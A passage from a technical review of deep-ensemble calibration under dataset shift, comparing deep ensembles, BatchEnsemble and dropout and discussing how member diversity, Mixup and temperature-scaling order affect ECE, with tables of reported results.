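The formula in Fort and colleagues' paper sums the members' divergences without dividing by $M$. If their code did the same, their figures are five times too large to compare with those in other papers, though the ratios between the methods would not change.

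From these measurements they argue that diversity explains the results of the 2019 benchmark. Averaging similar functions cannot reduce over-confidence, separately trained networks differ the most, and the difference is greatest under shift, which is where deep ensembles beat the other methods. The first claim follows from the inequality for averaged confidence, and the measurements support the others.

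However, this argument does not extend to calibration. Fort and colleagues reported accuracy and the Brier score under shift, but not ECE. By the identity for the Brier score, more diverse members of equal quality must give a better score whether or not the ensemble is better calibrated. The SVHN results do not help either, because calibration is undefined there. Connecting disagreement with calibration required measuring both on the same corrupted images.

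### How BatchEnsemble works

Zamyatin and colleagues did this in work they presented at a workshop in December 2025, and BatchEnsemble was one of the methods they tested. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, had proposed it to avoid the cost of storing and running several full networks. Each layer has one shared weight matrix $W$. Member $m$ adds only two short lists of numbers, $r^{(m)}$ with one entry per output of the layer and $s^{(m)}$ with one entry per input. The member's own weight from input $b$ to output $a$ is

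$$W^{(m)}_{ab} = W_{ab}\; r^{(m)}_a\; s^{(m)}_b$$

The computer multiplies the inputs by $s^{(m)}$, applies the shared matrix, and multiplies the outputs by $r^{(m)}$, without building these separate matrices, so all the members can run in a single pass. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. Four separate copies would need about 1.05 million, but a BatchEnsemble of four needs only 266,240. In the 18-layer network that Zamyatin and colleagues used, the whole ensemble had 11.22 million parameters, compared with 11.17 million for one network and 44.71 million for a deep ensemble of four.

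Training time fell less, because Zamyatin and colleagues repeated every training example for each member. Training took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for the single network.

### Disagreement and calibration on the same images

Zamyatin and colleagues compared a single network, dropout with four passes, a deep ensemble of four and a BatchEnsemble of four. They also tried a variant of BatchEnsemble that multiplies the individual entries of each image filter instead of whole channels, which gives the members more freedom. They trained each method five times with different random seeds and report averages. The shifted data are CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, the heaviest level.

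| Method | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Clean JSD | Shifted accuracy | Shifted ECE | Shifted JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 0.037 | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.176 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 0.022 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.088 |
| BatchEnsemble, filter variant | 93.1% | 0.025 | 0.010 | 52.1% | 0.275 | 0.039 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 0.002 | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.008 |
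| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | – | 55.8% | 0.323 | – |

On both clean and corrupted images, the methods whose members disagree more always have lower ECE. Disagreement also grows with the shift, as the popular explanation requires. JSD rises four- to fivefold for the deep ensemble, dropout and BatchEnsemble. This growth need not reflect anything special about ensembles, since Abe and colleagues found that disagreement on shifted data follows from the members' own uncertainty.

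The most informative comparison is between the deep ensemble and dropout, because they are almost equally accurate on the damaged images and a method can have a lower ECE just by being more accurate. The deep ensemble's ECE is 0.045 lower, a difference well beyond the variation between seeds. If both methods are over-confident at every level of confidence, their average confidence is their accuracy plus their ECE, or about 78% for the deep ensemble and 83% for dropout. The deep ensemble's better calibration comes entirely from its lower confidence, which is produced by twice as much disagreement between its members as dropout has between its predictions.

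This strengthens the case for diversity, but it doesn't rule out that any method of lowering confidence would also work. The entropy figures allow a partial check, because subtracting the JSD from an ensemble's entropy gives the average entropy of its members' individual predictions.

| Entropy on damaged images | Total | From disagreement (JSD) | Members' own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.593 | 0.176 | 0.417 |
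| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.449 | 0.088 | 0.361 |
| BatchEnsemble, filter variant | 0.544 | 0.039 | 0.505 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.400 | 0.008 | 0.392 |
| Single network | 0.327 | – | 0.327 |

Each member of a deep ensemble is an ordinary network, so its entropy should be about the same as the single network's. Instead, the members' entropy is 0.417 and the single network's is 0.327, a gap much larger than the error margins. Clean images show a similar mismatch (0.099 against 0.073). The cause is unclear. About a third of the deep ensemble's extra uncertainty over the single network came from higher entropy in the individual members, and the rest came from disagreement between them. The comparison therefore overstates the effect of diversity.

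The filter variant is a clearer case, because its calibration improved mostly for a reason other than diversity, even though its place in the ranking fits the diversity explanation. It lowered BatchEnsemble's ECE on damaged images from 0.308 to 0.275, although it was less accurate. Its entropy rose by 0.144, but only 0.031 of that came from disagreement between members. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the change mainly to individual members being less certain.

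Five rows, two of them versions of one method, are also too few to establish a relationship, and the methods differ in more than their diversity. The deep ensemble has four times as many weights as the others, and dropout weakens each pass by switching units off. Four passes probably understate what dropout can do, since four samples capture only 75% of the available variance by the formula for ensemble size. Even the most diverse method was badly over-confident, with an ECE of 0.206, 78% average confidence and 57.5% accuracy, so its members disagreed far less than good calibration required.

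### Why BatchEnsemble's members are nearly identical

Zamyatin and colleagues first note that BatchEnsemble restricts its members' weights. Dividing one member's weight matrix by another's, entry by entry, always gives the outer product of two vectors, no matter how long they are trained. Separately trained networks have no such constraint, so the combinations of weights that BatchEnsemble can reach have measure zero among those a deep ensemble can reach.

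This does not prove that the members must behave alike, because even a restricted set of weights can produce very different functions. Dropout in a fully connected layer has the same restriction, since switching off a unit multiplies its row of weights by zero. Yet in the CIFAR-10 experiment, dropout's passes had eleven times the JSD of BatchEnsemble's members. The restriction limits how far members can differ, but something in training must also have kept BatchEnsemble's members similar.

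Zamyatin and colleagues trained a small fully connected network, with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, on handwritten digits. They measured disagreement between ensemble members on ordinary digits, damaged digits and photographs of clothing. BatchEnsemble's members almost never disagreed on any of the three, and their weights had a cosine similarity close to 1. The members of a deep ensemble disagreed substantially and had dissimilar weights.

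The starting values probably contribute to the similarity between members. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the entries of $r$ and $s$ from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so every member began as a moderately distorted copy of the shared matrix. Two such members have an expected cosine similarity of about $1/(1+0.25)^2 = 0.64$ before any training. Training on the digits evidently brought them closer. All the members also saw the same examples, which removed another source of difference.

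Wen and colleagues instead initialized each entry of $r$ and $s$ randomly to +1 or −1, and split each batch of training examples between the members. With random signs, any two members start with opposite signs on about half their weights, so their expected initial cosine similarity is zero, as it is for separate random starts. The researchers considered both choices sources of diversity, and found that the random signs were sufficient without an extra training term to push members apart.

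### Conflicting results for BatchEnsemble

Wen and colleagues had found that BatchEnsemble performs much more like a real ensemble. On clean CIFAR-10 its ECE was 0.024, compared with 0.023 for a deep ensemble and 0.033 for a single network. On CIFAR-100 its ECE was 0.089, only slightly below the single network's 0.093 and well above the deep ensemble's 0.068. On more heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, BatchEnsemble was better calibrated than dropout on average, the reverse of what Zamyatin and colleagues found.

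Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the discrepancy largely to scale. Wen and colleagues trained a 32-layer network with four times the usual number of filters for 250 to 375 passes over the data, while the later study trained a lighter network for 75 passes. Wen and colleagues' single network was also better than those in the 2019 benchmark, so Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of the reported gain came from the larger network rather than from ensembling.

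Scale explains why all the results were better, but not why BatchEnsemble reached 95.9% accuracy when a single network of the same size in the same paper reached 95.3%. Part of that gap may come from BatchEnsemble training for 50% more passes, to make up for each member seeing only part of every batch. Wen and colleagues also suggest that scale helps members stay diverse, because when a network is large relative to its training data, its weights stay closer to where they started.

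They tested this by shrinking the training set. When trained on all of CIFAR-10, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed less than separate networks but more than dropout passes. With half the data or less, they disagreed about as much as separate networks. With a tenth of the data, BatchEnsemble reached 76.75% accuracy, the deep ensemble 76.77% and a single network 69.4%. Zamyatin and colleagues say in a footnote that the earlier paper did not analyse diversity in its members' predictions, but these experiments did.

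The two studies conflict over whether BatchEnsemble or dropout is better calibrated under corruption, but in both, the method whose members disagreed more was better calibrated. This is modest support for the diversity explanation from two independent sets of networks, although Wen and colleagues measured disagreement only on clean images.

Other results don't fit this pattern. On clean CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues found a normalised disagreement of 0.79 for BatchEnsemble, more than half that of the deep ensemble. But its ECE was 0.039, slightly worse than the single network's 0.035, while the deep ensemble's was 0.010. They then let each member learn its own settings for weight penalties and label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly softened labels and so tends to lower its confidence. Disagreement barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.82, but ECE fell to 0.017. The improvement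 probably came from changes in the members' own confidence.

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, compared ensembles of ten small networks on tables and time series. To create shift in the tables, they kept rows with extreme values of two influential features out of training and put them in the test set. BatchEnsemble roughly matched deep ensembles overall. When predicting from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000, it had the best ECE, Brier score and NLL under shift, although its members disagreed substantially less than the deep ensemble's. The shift was mild and hardly changed accuracy, so this is weaker evidence than a test on badly damaged photographs would give.

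Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks make it hard for BatchEnsemble to learn diverse members, because they already reuse each filter across the whole image. They acknowledge that this cannot explain the results on handwritten digits, where Zamyatin and colleagues used no convolutions. The initial values may account for some of the difference. Blørstad and colleagues found that a more elaborate initialization, designed to make the members uncorrelated, had no advantage over random signs.

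*LoMETab* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that engineers can adjust how similar ensemble members are. It replaces BatchEnsemble's multiplier with $1 + AB^{\top}$, where each member has its own narrow matrices $A$ and $B$. Wider matrices give the members more ways to differ, and larger random starting values push them further apart. On a particle-physics dataset, members with the smallest starting values disagreed on at most about 1% of cases, whatever the width, compared with 14% to 17% for members with large starting values.

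This comes closer to a controlled test, because the network design stays the same while diversity changes. Accuracy generally improved as the members became less alike, but calibration did not consistently improve. On the particle-physics data, the best setting had an ECE 38% below the 0.022 of a standard BatchEnsemble for tables. On the forest-cover data, every setting tested was worse calibrated than the standard version. The best of them was 2.6% more accurate, but its ECE was 15% higher than the standard version's already low 0.015. Choi and colleagues conclude that calibration "is not solved by more diversity alone". They measured calibration only on in-distribution data, where over-confidence is usually small, so extra disagreement between members has less to correct.

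## When averaging makes predictions under-confident

Averaging may have improved calibration in the 2019 benchmark only because it made over-confident networks less confident, rather than because the members were diverse. If so, averaging should harm calibration when the members are already calibrated or under-confident, as Rahaman and Thiery argue.

### The three members again, now calibrated

In the first worked example, three members gave 0.9 to the class they picked but were right only 60% of the time. Suppose instead that they are right 90% of the time, again with independent errors, so each has an ECE of zero. All three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and all three are wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so they agree on 73% of inputs.

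| Vote | Share of inputs | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 73% | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.099 |
| Split | 27% | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.267 |

The ensemble's ECE is 0.144, all of it from under-confidence. Averaging lowered mean confidence from 0.90 to 0.83 and raised accuracy from 0.90 to 0.97, and each change accounts for half of the gap. When the members are calibrated, less correlation makes the ensemble's calibration worse. Its ECE would be 0.072 if the members made identical predictions on half the inputs, and zero if they always did.

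The error arises because a plain average does not count agreement as evidence. When three independent witnesses, each 90% reliable, give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer is right 99.9% of the time, but the average of their confidences is still 0.9. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling gives the correct value, 0.9³/(0.9³ + 0.1³) = 0.999, but only because the errors are independent.

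The ensemble still forecasts better than any of its members, because its gain in resolution outweighs its loss of calibration. Its Brier score is 0.103, compared with 0.18 for a single member. The improvement equals the variance among the members, as it always does.

### Why calibrated members do not make a calibrated ensemble

Wu and Gales show that this problem does not depend on the numbers in the example. They start from the inequality for averaged confidence. In its simplest form, their argument applies to the whole test set. Suppose that every member's average confidence equals its accuracy, and that the same is true of the ensemble. Then

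$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ens}} = \mathrm{conf}_{\text{ens}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{conf}_m = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{acc}_m$$

The ensemble would be no more accurate than its average member, and there would be little reason to build it. Turned around, the argument gives a minimum for the under-confidence. If the members are calibrated in this sense, then

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ens}} - \mathrm{conf}_{\text{ens}} \;\ge\; \mathrm{acc}_{\text{ens}} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{acc}_m$$

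An ensemble of calibrated members is therefore under-confident by at least as much as averaging improves its accuracy. In the example, averaging improves accuracy by 0.072, and the under-confidence is twice that.

The same reasoning holds within a group of inputs if the members are calibrated on that group. Members that are calibrated overall can still be over-confident on the inputs where the ensemble has a particular confidence, so the bound need not hold in every bin. In experiments on CIFAR-100, Wu and Gales found that averaging calibrated networks gave under-confident predictions. They recommend calibrating the ensemble's prediction instead of the members. A single temperature either raises or lowers the confidence of every prediction, so they also fitted separate temperatures to different groups of predictions, which worked well and added few parameters.

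### Whether to average or calibrate first

Rahaman and Thiery tested the order of the two steps on small training sets, where over-confidence is usually worse. They trained 30 networks on as few as 1,000 CIFAR-10 images or 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, and did the same with three other image sets. They used Mixup, a common training technique that blends pairs of images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

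$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j \qquad\qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels in a proportion $\lambda$ drawn at random for each pair, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". Because the network is rarely trained on a label with all its weight on one class, it learns to be less confident. Mixup usually improves accuracy, but in these experiments it tended to leave single networks under-confident.

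They compared four procedures:

- **A:** average the predictions and do nothing else.
- **B:** fit a separate temperature to each network, then average.
- **C:** apply one shared temperature to all the networks, choosing the value that gives the best score after averaging.
- **D:** average first, then fit one temperature to the result. They call this "pool-then-calibrate".

Procedure D raises each averaged probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

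$$p^{*}_c = \frac{\bar p_c^{\,1/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p_k^{\,1/T}}$$

They repeated each comparison with 50 different validation sets, some with only 50 images. Procedures A and B generally did worse than C and D, which performed about equally well. Plain averaging greatly improved NLL and the Brier score but made ECE much worse. Pool-then-calibrate kept the NLL and Brier improvements and could halve the ECE of a plain ensemble. The best temperature for the average was always below 1, so calibration had to raise confidence. Under procedure C, the fitted temperature left each network slightly over-confident, which compensated for the confidence lost in averaging.

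In the worked example, a temperature of about 0.26 on the averaged prediction gives the lowest NLL. It raises the ensemble's confidence from 0.90 to 0.9998 on unanimous votes and from 0.63 to 0.89 on split ones, and cuts its ECE from 0.144 to 0.004. Procedure C cannot do this here, because a two-to-one vote averages to only 0.67 even when every member is completely certain, and the majority in split votes is right 90% of the time. Real networks vary in confidence from input to input, which may be why C does as well as D in practice.

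The problem is not limited to small training sets. Rahaman and Thiery also trained networks on all of CIFAR-100 without Mixup.

| CIFAR-100, full training set | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.170 | 0.411 |
| Average (A) | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each scaled | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.070 | 0.396 |
| Average of scaled networks (B) | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 | 0.331 |
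| Average, then scaled (D) | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 | 0.303 |

The first two rows show the familiar result that averaging over-confident networks improves calibration. When each network is already nearly calibrated, averaging instead raises the ECE from 0.021 to 0.132. The ensemble was 78% accurate but only about 65% confident, while its members were about 71% accurate and 71% confident. More than half of the ensemble's gap between accuracy and confidence therefore came from the gain in accuracy.

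Even plain averaging may have lowered confidence too far. The single networks' average confidence was at most 80.6% (their accuracy plus their ECE), and averaging their predictions cannot raise it. The ensemble was therefore over-confident by at most about two points overall, so some of its ECE of 0.059 must have come from under-confidence.

Ensembles that sample around a single network have the same problem. On CIFAR-100 with Mixup, averaging twenty Monte Carlo dropout predictions raised ECE from 0.049 to about 0.09. Averaging twenty samples from SWAG, which draws weights from a Gaussian fitted to one training run, raised it from 0.033 to 0.055.

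In one experiment on dataset shift, Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with strong Mixup and tested them on images with Gaussian noise. Averaging raised accuracy from 59.4% to 64.6%, but it also raised ECE from 0.066 to 0.151. Pool-then-calibrate reduced the ECE to 0.017 and gave the best Brier score. Averaging independently trained networks therefore does not always improve calibration under shift. The experiment used unusually little training data, strong Mixup and only one type of corruption, so it doesn't show how often averaging worsens calibration.

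They also looked at how calibration changes as test images become less like the training images. To measure the distance between images, they used a network that had learned image features without labels. For every amount of Mixup, the ensemble's confidence rose relative to its accuracy as the distance grew. Its predictions became less certain on unfamiliar images, but not by enough to match the fall in accuracy. An ensemble can therefore be under-confident on familiar images and over-confident on distant ones, and no single temperature corrects both.

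### Tuning members together

*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* extends the comparison to four kinds of data. The researchers trained ensembles of four networks on CIFAR-10 and on molecules represented as graphs, and ensembles of eight on forest-cover records and news articles. They compared no temperature scaling, a separate temperature for each member (procedure B) and one shared temperature (procedure C). The table gives the ensembles' ECE when they held out 5% of the training data to fit the temperatures.

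| Task | No scaling | Separate temperatures | Shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Molecules | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Forest cover | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| News articles | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

Calibrating the members separately made the ensemble worse than no calibration on three of the four tasks. A shared temperature was never worse than separate ones, but its benefits were small and it made the results worse for the molecules. One reason may be that 5% of the molecule training set is only about 164 molecules, too few to estimate a temperature reliably. Another may be that the researchers chose the temperature with the lowest NLL, which need not give the lowest ECE. In a check with one random seed, pool-then-calibrate and the shared temperature gave nearly identical results.

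The same logic applies to training. Engineers often stop training a network when its NLL on held-out data stops improving. The researchers compared this with stopping all members together when the ensemble's NLL stopped improving. Members then trained for longer, which usually worsened their own calibration and NLL, but the ensemble had lower error and NLL. Its ECE improved on three tasks and stayed about the same on the molecules. Slightly over-confident members can make a better ensemble than individually well-tuned ones because averaging reduces confidence.

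These gains did not depend on making the members more diverse. Longer training increased disagreement among the news classifiers, reduced it among the forest-cover networks and hardly changed it on the other two tasks. Weaker weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, worked better for the ensemble than for single networks on three of the four tasks. It lowered the ensemble's ECE from 0.009 to 0.006 on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 0.001 to 0.004 on forest cover.

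Another experiment did vary diversity. The researchers trained four-member BatchEnsembles on CIFAR-10 and changed only the random starting values of the members' own factors.

| CIFAR-10, four members | Error | ECE | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble, Gaussian start (standard deviation 0.1) | 11.0% | 0.058 | 0.007 |
| BatchEnsemble, Gaussian start (standard deviation 0.5) | 10.2% | 0.041 | 0.026 |
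| BatchEnsemble, random signs | 7.9% | 0.020 | 0.106 |
| Deep ensemble | 6.7% | 0.014 | 0.086 |

Among the BatchEnsembles, those with more disagreement had lower ECE. This supports the suspicion that starting values caused some of the conflict between earlier BatchEnsemble results. The comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity, because the random-sign version was also more accurate and trained for about three times as many epochs. The deep ensemble had lower ECE than the random-sign version despite having less disagreement. All these tests used in-distribution data, so they don't directly measure calibration under shift.

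### Mixup on clean and corrupted images

In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) trained large image networks with and without Mixup and studied them on clean and corrupted images. Mixup worsened the calibration of BatchEnsemble, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles on clean data. Wen and colleagues had expected Mixup and ensembling to complement each other, since each improves calibration on its own. On CIFAR-100, single networks trained with Mixup were already under-confident, and a BatchEnsemble trained with Mixup was more so.

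Wen and colleagues argue that Mixup treats two kinds of uncertainty as one. Its blended labels train a network to be unsure about images that have a clear answer. This compensates for over-confidence in a single network, which has no other way to represent uncertainty about what it has learned. In an ensemble, disagreement between members already represents that uncertainty and lowers confidence, so the two reductions add up. Label smoothing also harmed the ensembles' calibration, especially at high strength.

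AugMix, by contrast, did not make ensembles under-confident, because it blends an image with randomly altered copies of itself and leaves the label unchanged. Wen and colleagues also combined AugMix with Mixup. The table shows ECE on CIFAR-100 for ensembles of four, with the figures for corrupted images averaged over all corruption types and severities.

| Training images | BatchEnsemble, clean | BatchEnsemble, corrupted | Deep ensemble, clean | Deep ensemble, corrupted |
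|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.028 | 0.191 | 0.021 | 0.138 |
| Mixup | 0.097 | 0.088 | 0.094 | 0.089 |
| Mixup by class | 0.023 | 0.089 | 0.052 | 0.086 |
| AugMix | 0.030 | 0.071 | 0.051 | 0.067 |
| AugMix and Mixup | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.069 | 0.076 |
| AugMix and Mixup by class | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.053 | 0.059 |

Adding Mixup to AugMix raised BatchEnsemble's ECE from 2.96% to 4.19% on clean images but lowered it from 7.1% to 4.8% on corrupted ones. Adding Mixup to standard training had much larger effects in the same directions. The confidence explanation predicts this pattern because networks become more over-confident as corruption gets worse, so the low confidence that hurts calibration on clean images helps on corrupted ones. But on CIFAR-10, adding Mixup to AugMix slightly raised BatchEnsemble's ECE on corrupted images, from 2.6% to 2.8%.

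The "by class" rows show a correction that Wen and colleagues call CAMixup. After each pass through the training data, they measure accuracy and confidence for each class on held-out images. During the next pass they apply Mixup only to classes where confidence is at least as high as accuracy:

$$\lambda_k = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{acc}_k > \mathrm{conf}_k \\ \lambda & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

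Here $\lambda_k = 0$ means that class $k$ gets no Mixup. On CIFAR-10, the rule applied Mixup to difficult classes such as cats and dogs in more than 80% of passes, and to easy ones such as cars and ships in fewer than 10%. For BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-100 with AugMix, the rule reduced ECE to 2.35% on clean images and 4.4% on corrupted ones, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.03 points. On ImageNet, Mixup raised ECE only slightly, from 0.020 to 0.021, and the rule reduced it to 0.015.

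The correction worked less well for deep ensembles, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. On clean CIFAR-100 images, it reduced the deep ensemble's ECE from 0.094 to only 0.052, well above the 0.021 the ensemble had without Mixup. They suggest that Mixup makes deep ensembles more under-confident than BatchEnsembles but leave the reason open. Diversity is a likely reason, since separately trained networks disagree more and averaging therefore removes more of their confidence.

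The table also compares more diverse with less diverse ensembles under shift. The BatchEnsembles probably had much more similar members than the deep ensembles, because Wen and colleagues used the Gaussian starting values that gave little disagreement in the later experiment. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, both kinds of ensemble were 54.1% accurate with standard training, and the deep ensemble was better calibrated (ECE 0.138 against 0.191). With AugMix and Mixup, both were 69.3% accurate, but BatchEnsemble was better calibrated (0.048 against 0.076). The order also reversed on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the deep ensemble's ECE was lower than BatchEnsemble's with standard training (0.098 against 0.129) but higher with AugMix and Mixup (0.043 against 0.028).

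Less correlated members thus seem to have helped calibration under shift when training left the networks very over-confident, and harmed it when training had removed most of the over-confidence. These comparisons cover only two similar datasets and rely on an inference about diversity, but they match the worked examples. Accuracy was also equal within each CIFAR-100 pair, which rules it out as the cause.

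### When to calibrate members first

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, seem to give the opposite advice. They combine two very different models. The standard model is more accurate on in-distribution data. The robust model, trained or adapted to rely less on patterns that may not hold elsewhere, is more accurate on shifted data. They calibrate each model on in-distribution data, then average the probabilities.

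Calibrating the two models before averaging matters because they may be over-confident by different amounts. Suppose a standard model gives 0.99 to "landbird" and a robust model gives 0.80 to "waterbird". The average favours "landbird", by 0.595 to 0.405. If the standard model is right only 75% of the time when it is that confident, and the robust model is already calibrated, calibration lowers the 0.99 to 0.75 and "waterbird" wins by 0.525 to 0.475. Without calibration, the more over-confident model can determine the result even when its prediction is less likely to be right. Networks that differ only in their random starts are usually over-confident by similar amounts, so calibrating them first rarely changes which class wins.

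Kumar and colleagues tested this on 14 datasets. In 11 of them the shift was natural, such as satellite images from a different region or photographs instead of sketches, and the ensemble was 74.5% accurate on shifted data, against 72.3% for the robust model and 65.2% for the standard one. In the other three, the datasets' creators had reversed a misleading pattern, for example by putting landbirds on water, and the ensemble's accuracy generally fell between those of the two models. Over all 14 datasets, calibrating the two models before combining them raised the ensemble's accuracy on shifted data from 73.1% to 74.7%.

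On six of the datasets, a robust model paired with a standard one was 76.5% accurate under shift, compared with 76.2% for two robust models and 68.8% for two standard models. Most of the advantage over two standard models therefore came from including a robust model rather than from combining different models.

These gains are in accuracy, and Kumar and colleagues report ECE for the two separate models but not for the combination. After calibration on in-distribution data, the average ECE was 0.016 for the standard models and 0.023 for the robust ones, but on shifted data it rose to 0.113 and 0.068, respectively. Calibrating the members first makes their predictions comparable, but Wu and Gales's argument still applies to the average. An engineer who combines very different models could calibrate each one, average their predictions and then calibrate the result.

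### Fixed corrections and disagreement

Calibrating the average on clean data can worsen its calibration under shift, as the two worked examples show. The calibrated members (right 90% of the time) can stand for the networks on clean data, and the over-confident ones (right 60% of the time) for the same networks on shifted data.

| | ECE, clean | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 0 | 0.30 |
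| Average of three | 0.144 | 0.06 |
| Average, then scaled on clean data | 0.004 | 0.27 |

Averaging alone lowers confidence by 7 points on clean data and 19 points on shifted data. The drop is larger under shift because the members disagree more often when they make more mistakes. The temperature that corrects the under-confidence on clean data removes nearly all of the benefit under shift. Real networks may lose less, and the small-data ensemble even gained from temperature scaling on noisy images, because it was under-confident on those too. But an engineer who expects severe shift may reasonably accept some under-confidence on ordinary data.

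Lower confidence therefore explains why averaging helps over-confident networks and harms calibrated ones, why Mixup hurts on clean images and can help on corrupted ones, and why the more diverse ensemble is not always the better calibrated one. Diversity is unnecessary if the only goal is low ECE on a known kind of shifted data. In the example, lowering a single member's confidence to 0.60 would give it an ECE of zero on the shifted data, compared with 0.06 for the ensemble.

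Choosing 0.60, however, requires knowing the accuracy on the shifted data. That member would also assign 0.60 confidence to every prediction, even though the ensemble's unanimous votes are right 77% of the time and its split votes 60%. Disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence on the inputs it is more likely to get wrong, which a uniform correction cannot do. The ensemble therefore has a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated single member, 0.455 against 0.48.

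## Whether a single larger network does as well

A better single network, unlike a uniform correction, might lower its confidence on the right inputs, as an ensemble does. Abe and colleagues therefore compared ensembles with single networks that perform equally well, instead of with the ensembles' own members, and found that the ensembles kept almost no advantage on shifted data. Their evidence is stronger for accuracy and the Brier score than for calibration.

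### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

Fort and colleagues had credited diversity with the ensemble's advantage under shift. To test this, Abe and colleagues needed to separate diversity from the uncertainty that each member already expresses. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as

$$U(p) = 1-\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c^2$$

This is the chance that two labels picked at random according to the prediction would differ. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and 0.9 when ten classes share it equally. Expanding the squares in the formula for the variance between members gives

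$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{c=1}^{K}p_{m,c}^2 - \sum_{c=1}^{K}\bar p_c^{\,2}$$

and so

$$U(\bar p) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}U(p_m)$$

An ensemble's uncertainty is its members' average uncertainty plus their diversity. In the worked example with three members, each member's uncertainty is 0.18. The ensemble's uncertainty is also 0.18 when all three agree, but it rises to 0.46 when the vote splits because diversity adds 0.28.

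The split also shows how diversity affects calibration. $U(p)$ is the Brier score that a prediction would get on average if the true labels followed its probabilities. An over-confident model usually has a higher actual Brier score than this expected one. Averaging the members' predictions lowers the actual score by the variance and raises the expected score by the same amount, so it reduces the gap by twice the variance. The over-confident members in the example have a gap of 0.66 − 0.18 = 0.48 and a variance of 0.205, so the ensemble's gap is 0.48 − 2 × 0.205 = 0.07.

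This improvement of an ensemble over its own members therefore comes entirely from diversity. Abe and colleagues accept that diversity gives an ensemble a better Brier score and NLL than its members, but they dispute that it provides something a good single network lacks.

### Disagreement at a given level of uncertainty

If members diverge on unfamiliar inputs because the training data no longer constrain them, they should disagree more on shifted data even where they are individually no less certain. Abe and colleagues checked this with ten ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The shifted images included:

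- CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, new test sets that other researchers collected by the original procedures;
- CINIC-10, which has the CIFAR-10 classes but includes shrunken ImageNet photographs;
- the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

The members disagreed more on shifted images overall. But when Abe and colleagues compared inputs with the same average member uncertainty, the variance between members was nearly the same on familiar and shifted images. In most cases the difference was a few per cent or not statistically significant. The ensembles disagreed more under shift because each member was uncertain about more of the images.

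They contrast this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty depends on how far an input lies from its data. They fitted one to 25 points between 0 and 5 on a line and examined its predictions between −5 and 0. Its uncertainty about the underlying function was much higher there, even at points with the same level of noise. Ensembles of networks did not show this extra uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

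The result was less consistent on artificially corrupted images. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, for example, the members of a DenseNet ensemble disagreed considerably more than their uncertainty predicted. Abe and colleagues found no regular pattern in these exceptions and gave more weight to the natural shifts. That choice matters because Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles had their clearest advantage under heavy artificial corruption.

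The measurements of Zamyatin and colleagues allow a rough check on such images. Dividing the JSD by the ensemble's total entropy gives the share of uncertainty that comes from disagreement among its members.

| Share of entropy from disagreement | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, heaviest corruption | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 18% | 20% | 20% |
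| BatchEnsemble | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The deep ensemble's entropy more than quadrupled between clean and corrupted images, from 0.136 to 0.593, but the share that came from disagreement between members hardly changed. Each method seems to have its own fairly fixed ratio of disagreement to member uncertainty. These figures are averages over whole test sets, so they cannot replace a comparison of inputs at equal uncertainty, but they are consistent with its results.

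In the worked examples, members always gave 0.9 to the chosen class, and only the disagreement between them rose under shift. In real networks, however, members that disagree more under shift also tend to be less certain individually. One could therefore learn from familiar data how much disagreement goes with each level of member uncertainty, and use this to predict the average disagreement on shifted data fairly well. A single network that lowered its confidence by that amount would reproduce much of the ensemble's average effect.

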